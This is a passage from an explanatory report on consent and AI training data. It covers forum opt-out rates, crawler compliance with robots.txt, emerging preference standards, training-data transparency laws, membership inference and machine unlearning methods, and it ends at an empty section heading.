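In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Germany, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and found that between 0.70% (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic) opted out of AI training. This mostly agrees with the study by Longpre and colleagues. Their high figures are for tokens from very large sites, and only 3.4% of the domains in their random sample had a restrictive robots.txt. Lawenda also found that popular sites opted out between 3.6 and 13 times as often as the rest. A large commercial forum is therefore fairly likely to refuse AI crawlers, while a small hobby forum probably doesn't, although neither study measured hobby forums separately.

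Lawenda found that about three quarters of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and refuses AI training on its customers' behalf unless they change the setting. Archived copies suggest that Shoptet added the refusal to their files in a single update in August or September 2026. Without Shoptet, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%. Across the companies he studied, between 60% and 95% of sites refused AI training when refusal was the default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. It is unsettled whether a default legally counts as the copyright owner's own decision.

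The results resemble those of Hudson and Bruckman's chatroom experiment, in which almost nobody opted in or out. Because many forums share the same software, its makers could opt out thousands of them with one update, but the update would not be installed on forums that nobody maintains.

### Whether crawlers obey

The best-known training crawlers mostly obey opt-outs in robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports that seven crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, respected the file on its researchers' test sites. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 lesser-known crawlers run by third parties, 20 never requested the file.

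Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a larger test on a busy website at their university. They changed its robots.txt every two weeks, making the rules stricter each time, and measured what share of each crawler's requests followed them:

| Name the visitor gave | Only one folder allowed | Whole site blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 100% | 100% |
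| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 0% | 3% |

When the site blocked everything, only 26% of requests from automated visitors of all kinds complied. One website provides little evidence for judging a company, and the two studies report conflicting results for Applebot. Automated visitors also choose the name they give, so an impostor can make a company that complies look bad, and a company that crawls under the name of an ordinary web browser doesn't appear in the table.

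Chatbots also fetch pages while answering questions, and their developers often treat these visits differently from training crawls. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues set up their own websites, asked AI search services about the pages and read the server logs. Anthropic's program almost always checked robots.txt. OpenAI's never did, and apparently neither did xAI's, which identified itself as a browser. OpenAI states in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" when a user has asked for the page.

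OpenAI seems to have changed its practice, since ChatGPT-User obeyed a full block in both earlier studies. If so, a file that kept ChatGPT-User out in 2025 no longer worked in 2026. Chen and colleagues also found that three of the four companies reused stored copies of pages to answer other users' questions. A post could therefore keep appearing in answers for a day or more after its author deleted it.

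Even if every crawler complied with opt-outs, a forum's opt-out would protect only the copy on its own site. If the forum blocks GPTBot but another site has copied its threads, GPTBot can collect them there without breaking any rule.

### Page-level signals and a standard that isn't finished

Owners can also mark individual pages with a hidden tag or a line the server sends with the page. This is more precise than blocking a whole site, but still too coarse for a forum, where many people's posts share a page. Some tags, such as "noai", are informal and work only if a crawler's developer has programmed it to check for them. Few sites use a protocol designed for Europe's copyright rule. Lawenda found between 1 and 173 domains in each country with files refusing training under this protocol.

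Owners can also refuse in a licence or in their terms. Software may not be able to interpret the wording, and such refusals are rare. Lawenda estimates that fewer than one site in a thousand had terms refusing data mining or AI training.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that adopted the Archive header for Usenet in 2009, has been trying to replace these competing signals with one. It set up a working group in January 2025 and hoped to finish by that September, but missed the date. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) explains the delay. Participants objected that AI is a technique and not a purpose, and that search engines use it throughout, so a publisher who refused "AI" might unintentionally refuse search too. The group started again with categories based on how a text is used. By March 2026, according to IETF minutes,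 it had removed many contentious terms but was making little progress between meetings.

A new target of August 2026 has also passed. The September 2026 draft by Keller and Thomson, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, still carries a warning that its contents do not reflect a consensus. Its three categories are training a generative model, using a text as input to one, and search. A site could write "train-ai=n" to refuse training and still allow search. If the site states nothing, its preference is "unknown", and the draft leaves developers to decide what to do. If two statements about the same text conflict, the stricter one applies, so a member's refusal could in principle override a forum owner's permission.

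But members have no obvious way to state a preference about AI use. Illyes and Thomson (2026) offer two methods in a companion draft, *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, and both require control of the web server. They note that plain text has no standard place for such a statement, and they leave email to future work. Old Usenet posts and mailing-list messages are almost all plain text, and many began as email. They also state that a change to robots.txt does not apply retroactively to pages a crawler already has.

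The standard would not require anyone to follow a preference. The working group's charter, reproduced in *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*, excludes technical enforcement, auditing and central registries of preferences. If the standard is ever finished, its main benefit would be that developers could no longer say they hadn't understood the signal.

### Account settings and removal requests

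Some platforms give members an opt-out setting. Meta's European users, for example, can object to training on their public posts. Such a setting usually affects only the platform's own later training, and members depend on the company, and in some places a regulator, to make sure it works. The earlier surveys found that many people never notice these settings.

A setting on one platform also does not stop outsiders from copying its posts. Bluesky did not train models itself, but in late 2024 Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI company Hugging Face, published a dataset of a million Bluesky posts. After an outcry he removed the dataset and apologised for violating "principles of transparency and consent", as *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* recounts. Bluesky said it wanted to let users signal whether they consented, but compared such a signal to robots.txt, which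 outsiders can ignore.

The protest worked because Bluesky's users were still active and noticed the dataset, and its compiler was willing to listen. The users of a forum that closed in 2007 would have had no common place to learn that their posts had been collected. Even after the Bluesky protest, anyone who had already downloaded the dataset could keep it.

Authors can ask a corpus's compiler to remove their text. The Allen Institute for AI has a form for this, and the compilers of The Stack, a corpus of computer code, accept similar requests from programmers. A request usually affects only the next version of a corpus. In Europe the legal right to object may support a request, but elsewhere authors mostly rely on the compiler's goodwill. Programmers can make these requests more easily than most authors because public code is usually stored under an account they can prove is theirs. Forum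 posters must first learn that the corpus exists and find their words in it.

A shared registry would save authors from writing to every compiler. Spawning, a company co-founded by the artist Holly Herndon, runs one called Do Not Train, which has more than 1.5 billion entries. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion, among others, have respected it. The number of entries does not show how many people objected, because one person can register many works. Denise probably could not register a post whose original address no longer exists.

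### Three authors

Suppose Tomasz, Denise and Ruth all want to keep their words out of future training data. Tomasz now answers questions on an active programming forum. Denise's support forum has closed and survives only in archives. Ruth's message about the seatpost is gone, but two replies on other people's sites still quote it.

| | Tomasz (live forum) | Denise (closed forum) | Ruth (quoted in replies) |
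|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The forum's owner can block crawlers | Each archive's owner can block them | The owner of each site with a reply can block them |
| Page-level signal | The owner can mark the page, which affects everyone on it | An archive can mark its copy | A site can mark the reply, which also refuses for the person who wrote it |
| Account setting | He can use it if the forum has one | Her account no longer exists | A setting on her account would not cover the replies |
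| Removal request | He can prove the account is his | She must find a copy and show that she wrote it | The compiler must search other people's posts for her words |

Tomasz has the most control, but he still needs the owner's help to keep crawlers out. Denise's forum has closed, so there is no longer anyone who can change its robots.txt. Ruth has difficulty because most systems attach a post to one account, and that account is not hers.

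None of these measures affects a corpus that already exists. The pages in RefinedWeb date from 2008 to February 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that summer. Even if an owner blocked GPTBot the day it was announced, any copies of the site's pages in RefinedWeb stayed there, and developers can still use them.

Website owners and the members who write the posts can also want different things, as Reddit's licensing deals show. The growth in restrictions since 2023 is therefore good evidence of the owners' wishes but weak evidence of what members want.

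### What refusal costs

Small sites may have to choose between opting out of AI training and appearing in search results, because some companies use the same crawler for search and AI. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new protocol, cites the internet company Cloudflare's description of this problem. A forum that disappears from search results gets fewer new members, and fewer people benefit from its old answers.

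Blocking crawlers also affects people who have nothing to do with AI companies. Longpre and colleagues found that some site owners blocked non-profit archives to keep AI developers from getting their pages there, while others blocked all crawlers because that was easier than naming each one. By April 2024, domains that supplied 13.3% of the tokens in C4's largest sources blocked Common Crawl, and domains that supplied 3.2% blocked the Internet Archive. More than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, many of them on subjects other than AI.

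Blocking web archives may cause a loss that only becomes obvious later. If the forum closes, its conversations can disappear completely, as the Texas Instruments owners discovered when Delphi closed their forum. Some members of a support forum might welcome that, but a technical community could lose the only record of how to repair something.

The remaining text may also be less representative. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), quoted by Lawenda, found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Lawenda adds that the defaults of a few companies could determine how much Czech, Slovak or Hungarian text is available for training. In a small language, a single large forum may hold much of the informal writing on a subject. If that forum opts out, models may become worse at its members' language. Nobody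 has measured the size of this effect for forums, and a community may still decide that its privacy matters more.

The refusals can also distort research on opt-outs, because studies often take their lists of websites from Common Crawl, which leaves out most sites that block it. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, Lawenda found that 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on the Common Crawl list.

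### Asking first

Critics of opt-outs want developers to use only text whose authors have agreed. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that an opt-out is ineffective once a model has trained on a work, and that authors cannot realistically opt out of every AI system. It also objects that authors must either accept every future use of a model or refuse training and give up uses they would have welcomed.

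Opt-in worked for *FicSim*, whose compilers could write to a small number of living authors. For old forums, it would leave out nearly everything, because compilers could reach few authors and fewer would answer. That would protect Denise, who probably wants protection, but also exclude thousands of technical answers whose authors would have been happy to share them. Opt-in seems right for support forums but too strict for most programming lists.

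*From Clicks to Consensus* proposes that a group decide on everyone's behalf. A public authority would choose the members by lottery, adjusting the selection so that the group resembled the wider population. The assemblies on which the idea is based typically have between 30 and 200 members. The group would hear from the company and independent experts, discuss the proposal, and then accept it, reject it or set conditions. The authority would pass on only recommendations that at least 75% of the members supported.

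The paper describes a hypothetical assembly that refuses consent to training. Real assemblies have discussed how AI should behave, some in collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the paper gives no example of one that decided whether a company could train on people's old data.

The idea has one important advantage for old discussions, since it doesn't require finding each author. An assembly can also include people who never posted, so somebody like Ruth's brother could have a say. But a majority would be deciding about other people's medical histories. The paper proposes separate assemblies for groups with particular concerns, but someone would have to identify those groups first. European law also has no provision for a panel to consent on a person's behalf. The paper suggests adding a new legal basis or writing assembly decisions into industry codes of conduct.

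A live forum could simply let its members vote now on whether to admit AI crawlers. The people voting in 2026 will not be the people who wrote the posts in 1999, but they are more likely than an AI developer to know what those writers expected. The forum could also let anyone remove their own posts before the result took effect, which would protect members who lost the vote.

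## Tracing where training text came from

Denise can't ask a developer to leave out her posts unless she knows the developer has them. Provenance tracking means recording or recovering where training text came from, who wrote it and on what terms. It is easiest while the corpus is being built, because whoever copies a forum knows which forum it is. If nobody keeps a record, outsiders have to search the corpus later or test the finished model, which gives much weaker evidence.

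### Datasheets and licence audits

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. The compilers answer standard questions about why they made the dataset, where the data came from and how they cleaned it. Some questions are about the people in the data, including whether the compilers notified them and whether they consented. DataComp-LM's developers gave such an answer when they admitted that they had notified nobody.

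A datasheet describes a whole dataset, so Denise could learn from one that a corpus includes health forums but not that it includes her. Datasheets are also voluntary, and developers often skip such documentation. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of the Hugging Face website in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent document for a model.

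The Data Provenance Initiative, the research group behind *Consent in Crisis*, checks whether datasets are labelled with the correct licences. For an audit published in 2024, it traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly used to fine-tune models after pretraining, back to their sources. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of them and often listed the wrong one for the rest.

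Even a correct licence may not include permission from the people who wrote the text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the licence commonly attached to large web corpora, including Dolma, covers only the collection. Each document's author keeps the copyright in that document. A developer can therefore follow Dolma's licence without having permission from anyone whose Reddit posts are in the dataset.

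### What the law makes developers publish

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires them to name the large public datasets they used. For pages they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, or fewer if the company is small. They don't have to list individual pages.

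A full list could tell Tomasz that his programming forum was a source, but it would probably leave out small hobby forums. It also gives only the main part of each address, so a Usenet post crawled from Google Groups would appear only as google.com. The biggest gap is that developers report Common Crawl by name as a public dataset, without listing the sites in it. The Commission recommends that developers tell copyright holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary.

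OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives even less detail. Where the template asks for domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "community and general-interest sites". It says that it obtained private datasets from third parties but doesn't name them, so the summary doesn't show whether it bought a Usenet archive. It also says that its crawled data dates from about March 2013, more than two years before the company existed, but doesn't explain who collected the earliest pages.

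OpenAI says that when a site blocks its GPTBot crawler, it also applies the block to public web datasets, where it can find the signals. Blocking GPTBot today might therefore keep a forum's old pages out of OpenAI's future models, even if Common Crawl saved copies years ago, but outsiders cannot check whether this works.

Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from the largest developers in January 2026. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, had found 80 summaries, and another 46 models appeared to lack one. The lab gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Small open projects such as Switzerland's Apertus did best. The grades depend on the researchers' own scoring system, but the main omission is clear. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20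 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

The EU's AI Office has been able to fine developers over their training-data summaries since 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests three weeks later. But the Office will not check whether a developer used a particular person's work.

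California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to systems released since January 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) counts twelve categories of information that developers must publish about their datasets, including the sources, the dates of collection, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that developers don't have to provide a searchable list of works.

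xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to overturn the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. In March a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, though the law firm Jones Walker stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. An appeals court heard xAI's challenge on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later. California can enforce the law in the meantime, but had not yet done so when Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, examined the case in January.

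| Record | Smallest thing it describes | What Denise could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset or one of its parts | Whether the compiler used health forums and asked anyone |
| Licence audit | A dataset | What others may do with the collection |
| EU summary | A website, if the developer answers fully | Whether the site hosting her posts was a major source |
| California summary | A dataset | Whether the data include any personal information |

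*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares these laws to nutrition labels. The comparison explains why the laws help authors so little. A nutrition label helps people decide whether to eat a food, but Denise is like a farmer trying to find out whether the factory used her wheat.

### Searching an open corpus

If a developer publishes the whole corpus, people can look for their own words. Reading through trillions of tokens for each search would take too long, so a system called infini-gram uses an index known as a suffix array. Suppose the entire corpus is "soak the post in ammonia and soak the rag". The software numbers the nine words, then sorts the numbers alphabetically by the text that starts at each one:

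5, 6, 4, 3, 9, 1, 7, 2, 8

Number 5 comes first because the text from there begins with "ammonia". Numbers 1 and 7 are next to each other because the text from both begins with "soak the". Sorting the list this way groups all occurrences of a phrase together. To find a phrase, the software checks the middle of the list, works out which half the phrase must be in, and repeats the process on that half. With three trillion tokens, about as many as Dolma has, it needs around 42 steps to find the first occurrence and 42 to find the last.

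*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to trace a model's output back to its training data. The software finds the longest stretches of an answer that also occur word for word in the corpus, then retrieves the documents that contain them. It ranks these documents with a standard search formula that favours those sharing the answer's rarer words.

Exact matching fails when someone has altered the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token passages, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. The ">" in front of quoted lines would break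 up Ruth's paragraph in the same way, so a search for the whole paragraph might find her original post but miss the replies that quote it.

A match on a distinctive sentence is strong evidence that the post is in the corpus. It doesn't prove that a model wrote a particular answer because of that post, since the model may have learned the same thing from many other documents. Kandpal and colleagues describe tracing a model's predictions to the texts that influenced them as an open research problem. To run such a search, Ruth would have to remember what she wrote in 1998 or find a copy in another archive. Anyone can use the same index, so if the compiler left names in the text, a stranger can search for hers much as DejaNews users could.

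### Testing a finished model

The developers of the best-known chatbots don't publish their corpora, so authors can only examine the model. Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In a simple version, the tester gives the model a post and calculates the model's average error per token. The error is measured as in training, by −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears.

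A low error suggests that the model may have trained on the post, but it could also mean that the post is full of common phrases. A stronger test therefore uses shadow models, which imitate the model in question. The tester trains some with the post and some without it, then checks which group's error on the post is closer to the real model's. Few people could afford to do this for a large chatbot, and the tester would also need training data similar to the developer's.

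*Beyond Data Privacy*, a 2025 review, found that these tests work much better on fine-tuned models than on pretrained ones, where they have had limited success. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) tried one of the strongest tests on models of up to a billion parameters, each trained on known data. In practical conditions, the test had less than a 70% chance of ranking a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. Guessing would give 50%.

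That helps Denise very little. Suppose a test flags 65% of the posts that were in the training data and 35% of those that were not, which corresponds to a score of about 0.7. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that her post was in the training data, a positive result would raise her estimate only to 65%, which is hardly enough to accuse a company of anything.

A single short post is particularly hard to trace. It may have appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, so it had very little effect on the model, and an average over so few tokens is unreliable anyway. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that near-copies make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. If a corpus contains a reply that quotes Ruth but not her original message, it would be misleading to say either that her post was in the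 data or that it wasn't. A lightly reworded post can also keep the sensitive details without matching the original.

Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that these tests cannot prove that a model trained on someone's data. To show that a positive result is unlikely to be a false alarm, an accuser would need to know how often the test flags similar texts that the model never saw. Nobody outside the company can be sure which texts those are. Newer posts from the same forum are an unreliable comparison because they discuss different things in different words, so the test may only be distinguishing old posts from new ones.

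Testing many posts together is more promising, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent work has moved towards this. Suppose training shifts a post's score by an average of a tenth of the normal variation between posts. That shift is too small to detect in one post. But the random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of posts, so over 2,500 independent posts the shift would be 0.1 × √2,500 = 5 times the remaining random variation. With a fair comparison group, a forum's owner could therefore detect training that no single member could.

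Zhang and colleagues suggest creating that comparison in advance. A live forum could generate a thousand random strings, publish one on its pages and keep the rest secret. A later model that hadn't trained on the published string would have only a one in a thousand chance of predicting it best. This method can't help with posts that crawlers collected years ago.

### The Common Pile and the limits of an open licence

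Tracing would matter less if developers trained only on text they clearly had permission to use. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether this is practical by building the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. All of it is in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose.

Online discussion makes up 165 gigabytes, or about 2% of the collection. It comes from Stack Exchange, the Ubuntu chat logs since 2004, and comments on software projects hosted by GitHub. The compilers left out Hacker News because they couldn't be confident that the commenters had granted its licence. They list no Usenet archive. An ordinary web forum could qualify only if everything on it had a suitable Creative Commons licence.

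They then trained two seven-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared these with models of the same size that other developers had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The one-trillion-token model scored higher than comparable models, including Meta's first Llama model, on more than half of eleven benchmarks, and did especially well on programming and questions about academic subjects. The two-trillion-token model was competitive with Llama 2, although its training repeated some sources up to 16 times.

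The Comma models did worse on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can predict the likely next step in everyday situations. The one-trillion-token model also did worse on PIQA, which tests practical knowledge of physical objects. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on text about hobbies, sports and personal experiences, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. Ruth's advice about a stuck seatpost is an example of such text. Excluding old forums may weaken models in these areas, but Kandpal and colleagues didn't add forums back to measure the effect.

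The results show that developers could have built models like those of 2023 without unlicensed text, but not that they could build today's best models that way. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the benchmarks, and there may not be nearly enough openly licensed text for a training run of that size.

Like Reddit's terms, an open licence gives legal permission but not consent to a specific purpose. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose one may never have considered AI training, although many licences cover media "now known or hereafter devised". Authors generally can't withdraw the licence, as Stack Overflow users discovered when they tried to delete their answers.

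Some authors didn't choose the licence. Under GitHub's terms, a comment has the same licence as the project it is about, so someone who reports a bug in a stranger's program releases their words under a licence the stranger chose. Someone who asked for help in an Ubuntu channel may not have known that its logs were in the public domain. Still, an open licence is much better evidence of willingness to share than a post being on the web, particularly for technical answers like Tomasz's.

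### Keeping track of authors without exposing them

Tracing text well requires details that careful compilers remove. The University of Alberta deleted the headers from Usenet posts, which protected authors from curious readers but also left them unable to ask for their posts to be removed. Licences can give compilers a reason to keep authors' names, because Creative Commons text usually has to credit its author. Kandpal and colleagues removed email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses before training, but anyone who redistributes the licensed text still has to give that credit.

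A compiler could reduce the conflict by publishing the text without names and keeping a separate, restricted record of where each message came from. For Usenet, the record could replace each message's identifier with a code computed from the identifier and a secret key. Ruth could find her message's identifier in another archive and send it to the compiler, who would compute the code and look up her post. The key is necessary because anyone with a copy of Usenet could otherwise compute all the codes and match them to the original messages.

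The same record could cover quotations, because a Usenet reply normally lists the identifiers of the messages it answers. A compiler who kept coded versions of those identifiers could also find the replies to Ruth. The Usenet collection for sale omits the list, so authors can't use that collection to find where others quoted them.

A restricted record adds little risk while the original posts are still online under their authors' names. Deciding whether to keep it is harder if every public copy of Denise's forum disappears, since the compiler's record might then be the only link between her and her diagnosis. But destroying the record would make it much harder for her to have her posts removed, because she would need it to define the forget set, the exact text she wants a model to forget.

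## Whether a trained model can be made to forget an author

Suppose Denise has found her posts about multiple sclerosis, and a developer agrees to remove them from a model it has already trained. Deleting the posts from the corpus is easy but doesn't change the model's weights. Machine unlearning is an attempt to change the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data to be removed, called the forget set. Researchers have worked on this since at least 2015, partly because of the European right to erasure, but they have no method for large language models that guarantees this result without heavy computation.

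### What counts as forgetting

Training involves chance. The software shuffles the text, for example, so two runs on the same corpus produce different weights, and there is no single correct "model without Denise" to aim for. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore compare the full range of models each procedure could produce. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the corpus, *F* the forget set and *U* the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set of possible models *S*,

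Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *F*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*A*(*D* − *F*) ∈ *S*]

The left side describes training on everything and then unlearning *F*, while the right side describes training from scratch without *F*. If the two are equal, nobody who receives a model can tell which procedure produced it. Weaker definitions let the two sides differ slightly, much as differential privacy does.

Denise can't check this by examining the model she is given, because training on different corpora can produce the same weights, and training twice on the same corpus can produce different weights. The evidence has to come from the procedure the developer followed, so she would have to trust the developer or find someone who could inspect its work.

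Even exact unlearning does not guarantee privacy. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of its patients take a certain drug, and the number drops from 11 to 10 when Denise has her record deleted. Anyone who knows about her request can tell that she took the drug. Deletions can also expose the people who stay. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes a task, constructed by Cohen and colleagues, that can be done with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. After a few deletions, an attacker can reconstruct almost all of the remaining data. This result is theoretical, not a test of a chatbot, but it is a reason to be careful about letting outsiders compare a model before and after a deletion. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) discusses stricter definitions, including differential privacy strong enough to cover all the deleted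 people as a group.

### Retraining all or part of a model

Retraining a model from scratch without the posts to be forgotten produces one that never learned from them. A developer could handle many people's requests in one run, but each run would still cost as much as training a new model.

Bourtoule and colleagues' method, SISA, reduces the retraining needed to remove a post. The developer divides the corpus into separate parts called shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by a vote or an average. A post in shard 7 has influenced only model 7, so only that model needs retraining. The developer also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model's weights before adding each one. Retraining can then start from the last version saved before the post was added. With *S* shards and *R* slices per shard, the best possible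 speed-up for a single request is (*R* + 1)*S*/2, or 510 times with 20 shards and 50 slices.

The measured gains were much smaller because the researchers processed several requests together that affected different shards. With eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. With 39 requests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, it was 1.36 times as fast and lost 19.45 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points. Sharding stopped saving time once there were about three times as many requests as shards.

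This method works poorly for old discussions because their copies are scattered. If a developer assigned the 24 copies of Ruth's paragraph to 20 shards at random, about 14 shards would contain at least one. Keeping each thread in one shard would help, but the developer has to arrange this before training and cannot apply SISA to a model already trained in the usual way. For a chatbot, the developer would also have to run many models to produce each word, each trained on only a fraction of the text.

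### Changing the weights of a finished model

Most research on unlearning in language models studies approximate methods that need less computation. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the weights to raise the error, −log *p*, on the forget set. This makes the model less likely to continue Ruth's sentence with "ammonia". But −log *p* has no upper limit, and the same weights produce all of the model's other text, so if the process goes on too long, the model can no longer write sensibly about anything.

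A common remedy is to add a retain set, *R*, of text the model should still handle well. The software then minimises

−*L*(*F*) + *L*(*R*),

where *L* is the average error. This raises the error on the forget set while keeping it low on the rest.

Preference-style methods borrow from the training that teaches chatbots which answers people like. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as a collection of rejected answers. Let *r* be the probability that the changed model gives a text, divided by the probability the original gave it. NPO minimises the average of

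(2/β) log(1 + *r*^β),

where β controls how far the model may move from the original. The formula pushes *r* down, but less and less strongly as it falls. With the usual β of 0.1, the push has dropped to about 40% of its initial strength by the time a text is a million times less likely than before. This makes NPO less destructive than gradient ascent. A simpler method trains the model to answer "I do not know" to questions about the forget set.

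Other methods edit the model's weights or its internal representations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To use a task vector, the developer trains a copy of the model heavily on the forget set, measures how the copy's weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original model's weights. *KUDA* (2026) presents a method that moves the representations of the forget set away from their original values, so that later parts of the model can no longer use them as before.

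Some of these methods need only the model and the forget set, which would suit a developer that no longer has the corpus. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* that unlearning with only these two things is not always possible. For example, a simple program might remember only the largest number it has seen. It stores 9 after reading either 3, 7 and 9 or 3, 5 and 9. To forget 9, it should store 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, but no one can tell which from the stored 9. Developers who want to be able to delete text later may therefore have to keep more information about everyone's text now.

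### Filters that only block outputs

An output filter checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks those that contain, for example, Ruth's telephone number. The model itself is unchanged. A filter is inexpensive, takes effect at once, and may be all that Ruth wants. But to recognise the number, the filter needs the number itself or a code computed from it. It also protects her only in the developer's own service, because people who have downloaded the weights can run the model without the filter.

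Filters block exact strings better than ideas. A filter can easily find a telephone number, but detecting a reworded description of Denise's illness requires interpreting the answer.

### What TOFU and MUSE measured

To test an unlearning method properly, researchers need a model that never saw the data to be forgotten. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made this practical by inventing 200 writers, with 20 questions and answers about each. They taught these to existing models in a short extra round of training, then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the writers. For comparison, they trained other models only on the remaining writers.

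For each question, the evaluation calculated the ratio between the probability a model gave to several wrong answers and the probability it gave to a reworded correct one. A statistical test then checked whether these ratios looked the same in the unlearned model and the comparison model. A p-value below 0.05 meant the test had detected a difference.

The four methods tested did poorly. With two writers to forget, none reached the p-value of 0.05 needed to pass the test. With more writers, some passed, but only by ruining the model. One ruined model answered a question about a writer's future plans with "running running running". Later methods did far better, and *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports a p-value of 0.99 for two writers. However, two writers provide only 40 questions, so the test can miss quite large differences between the two sets of ratios. A high p-value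 is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks.

TOFU became the standard test of unlearning, but its fictitious authors are much easier for a model to forget than Denise. The researchers knew exactly which text mentioned each author, and the models had learned that text recently and from a single source. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the right forget set, the text a model should forget, is a separate problem that they did not address.

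Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, used real text, including BBC news articles published after the model they tested. They scored how closely the model's output matched the articles and the correct answers to questions about them, from 0 to 100:

| Model | Repeats forgotten articles | Answers questions about them | Answers questions about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
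| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| NPO with a retain set | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| Task vector | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

The goal is to match the second row rather than reach zero, because a model that was not trained on an article can still predict some of its words and answer some questions about it. Gradient ascent scored zero because it destroyed the model, and the task vector had almost no effect. NPO with a retain set stopped the model from reproducing the articles but left most of its ability to answer questions about them.

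A model that is unusually bad at predicting Denise's posts can also expose her, because a person who has copies of them can infer that she asked for their removal. Most of the methods failed this check, leaving the model either too good or too bad at predicting the removed text. The models also got worse as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and when the researchers made four removal requests in a row. Real requests would arrive one after another, and a developer with a legal deadline of about a month could not always wait to combine them.

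*OpenUnlearning* (2025) argues that results from different research groups are hard to compare because the groups use different tests, and it offers a common framework with eight unlearning methods and ten measures.

### Forgotten text that comes back

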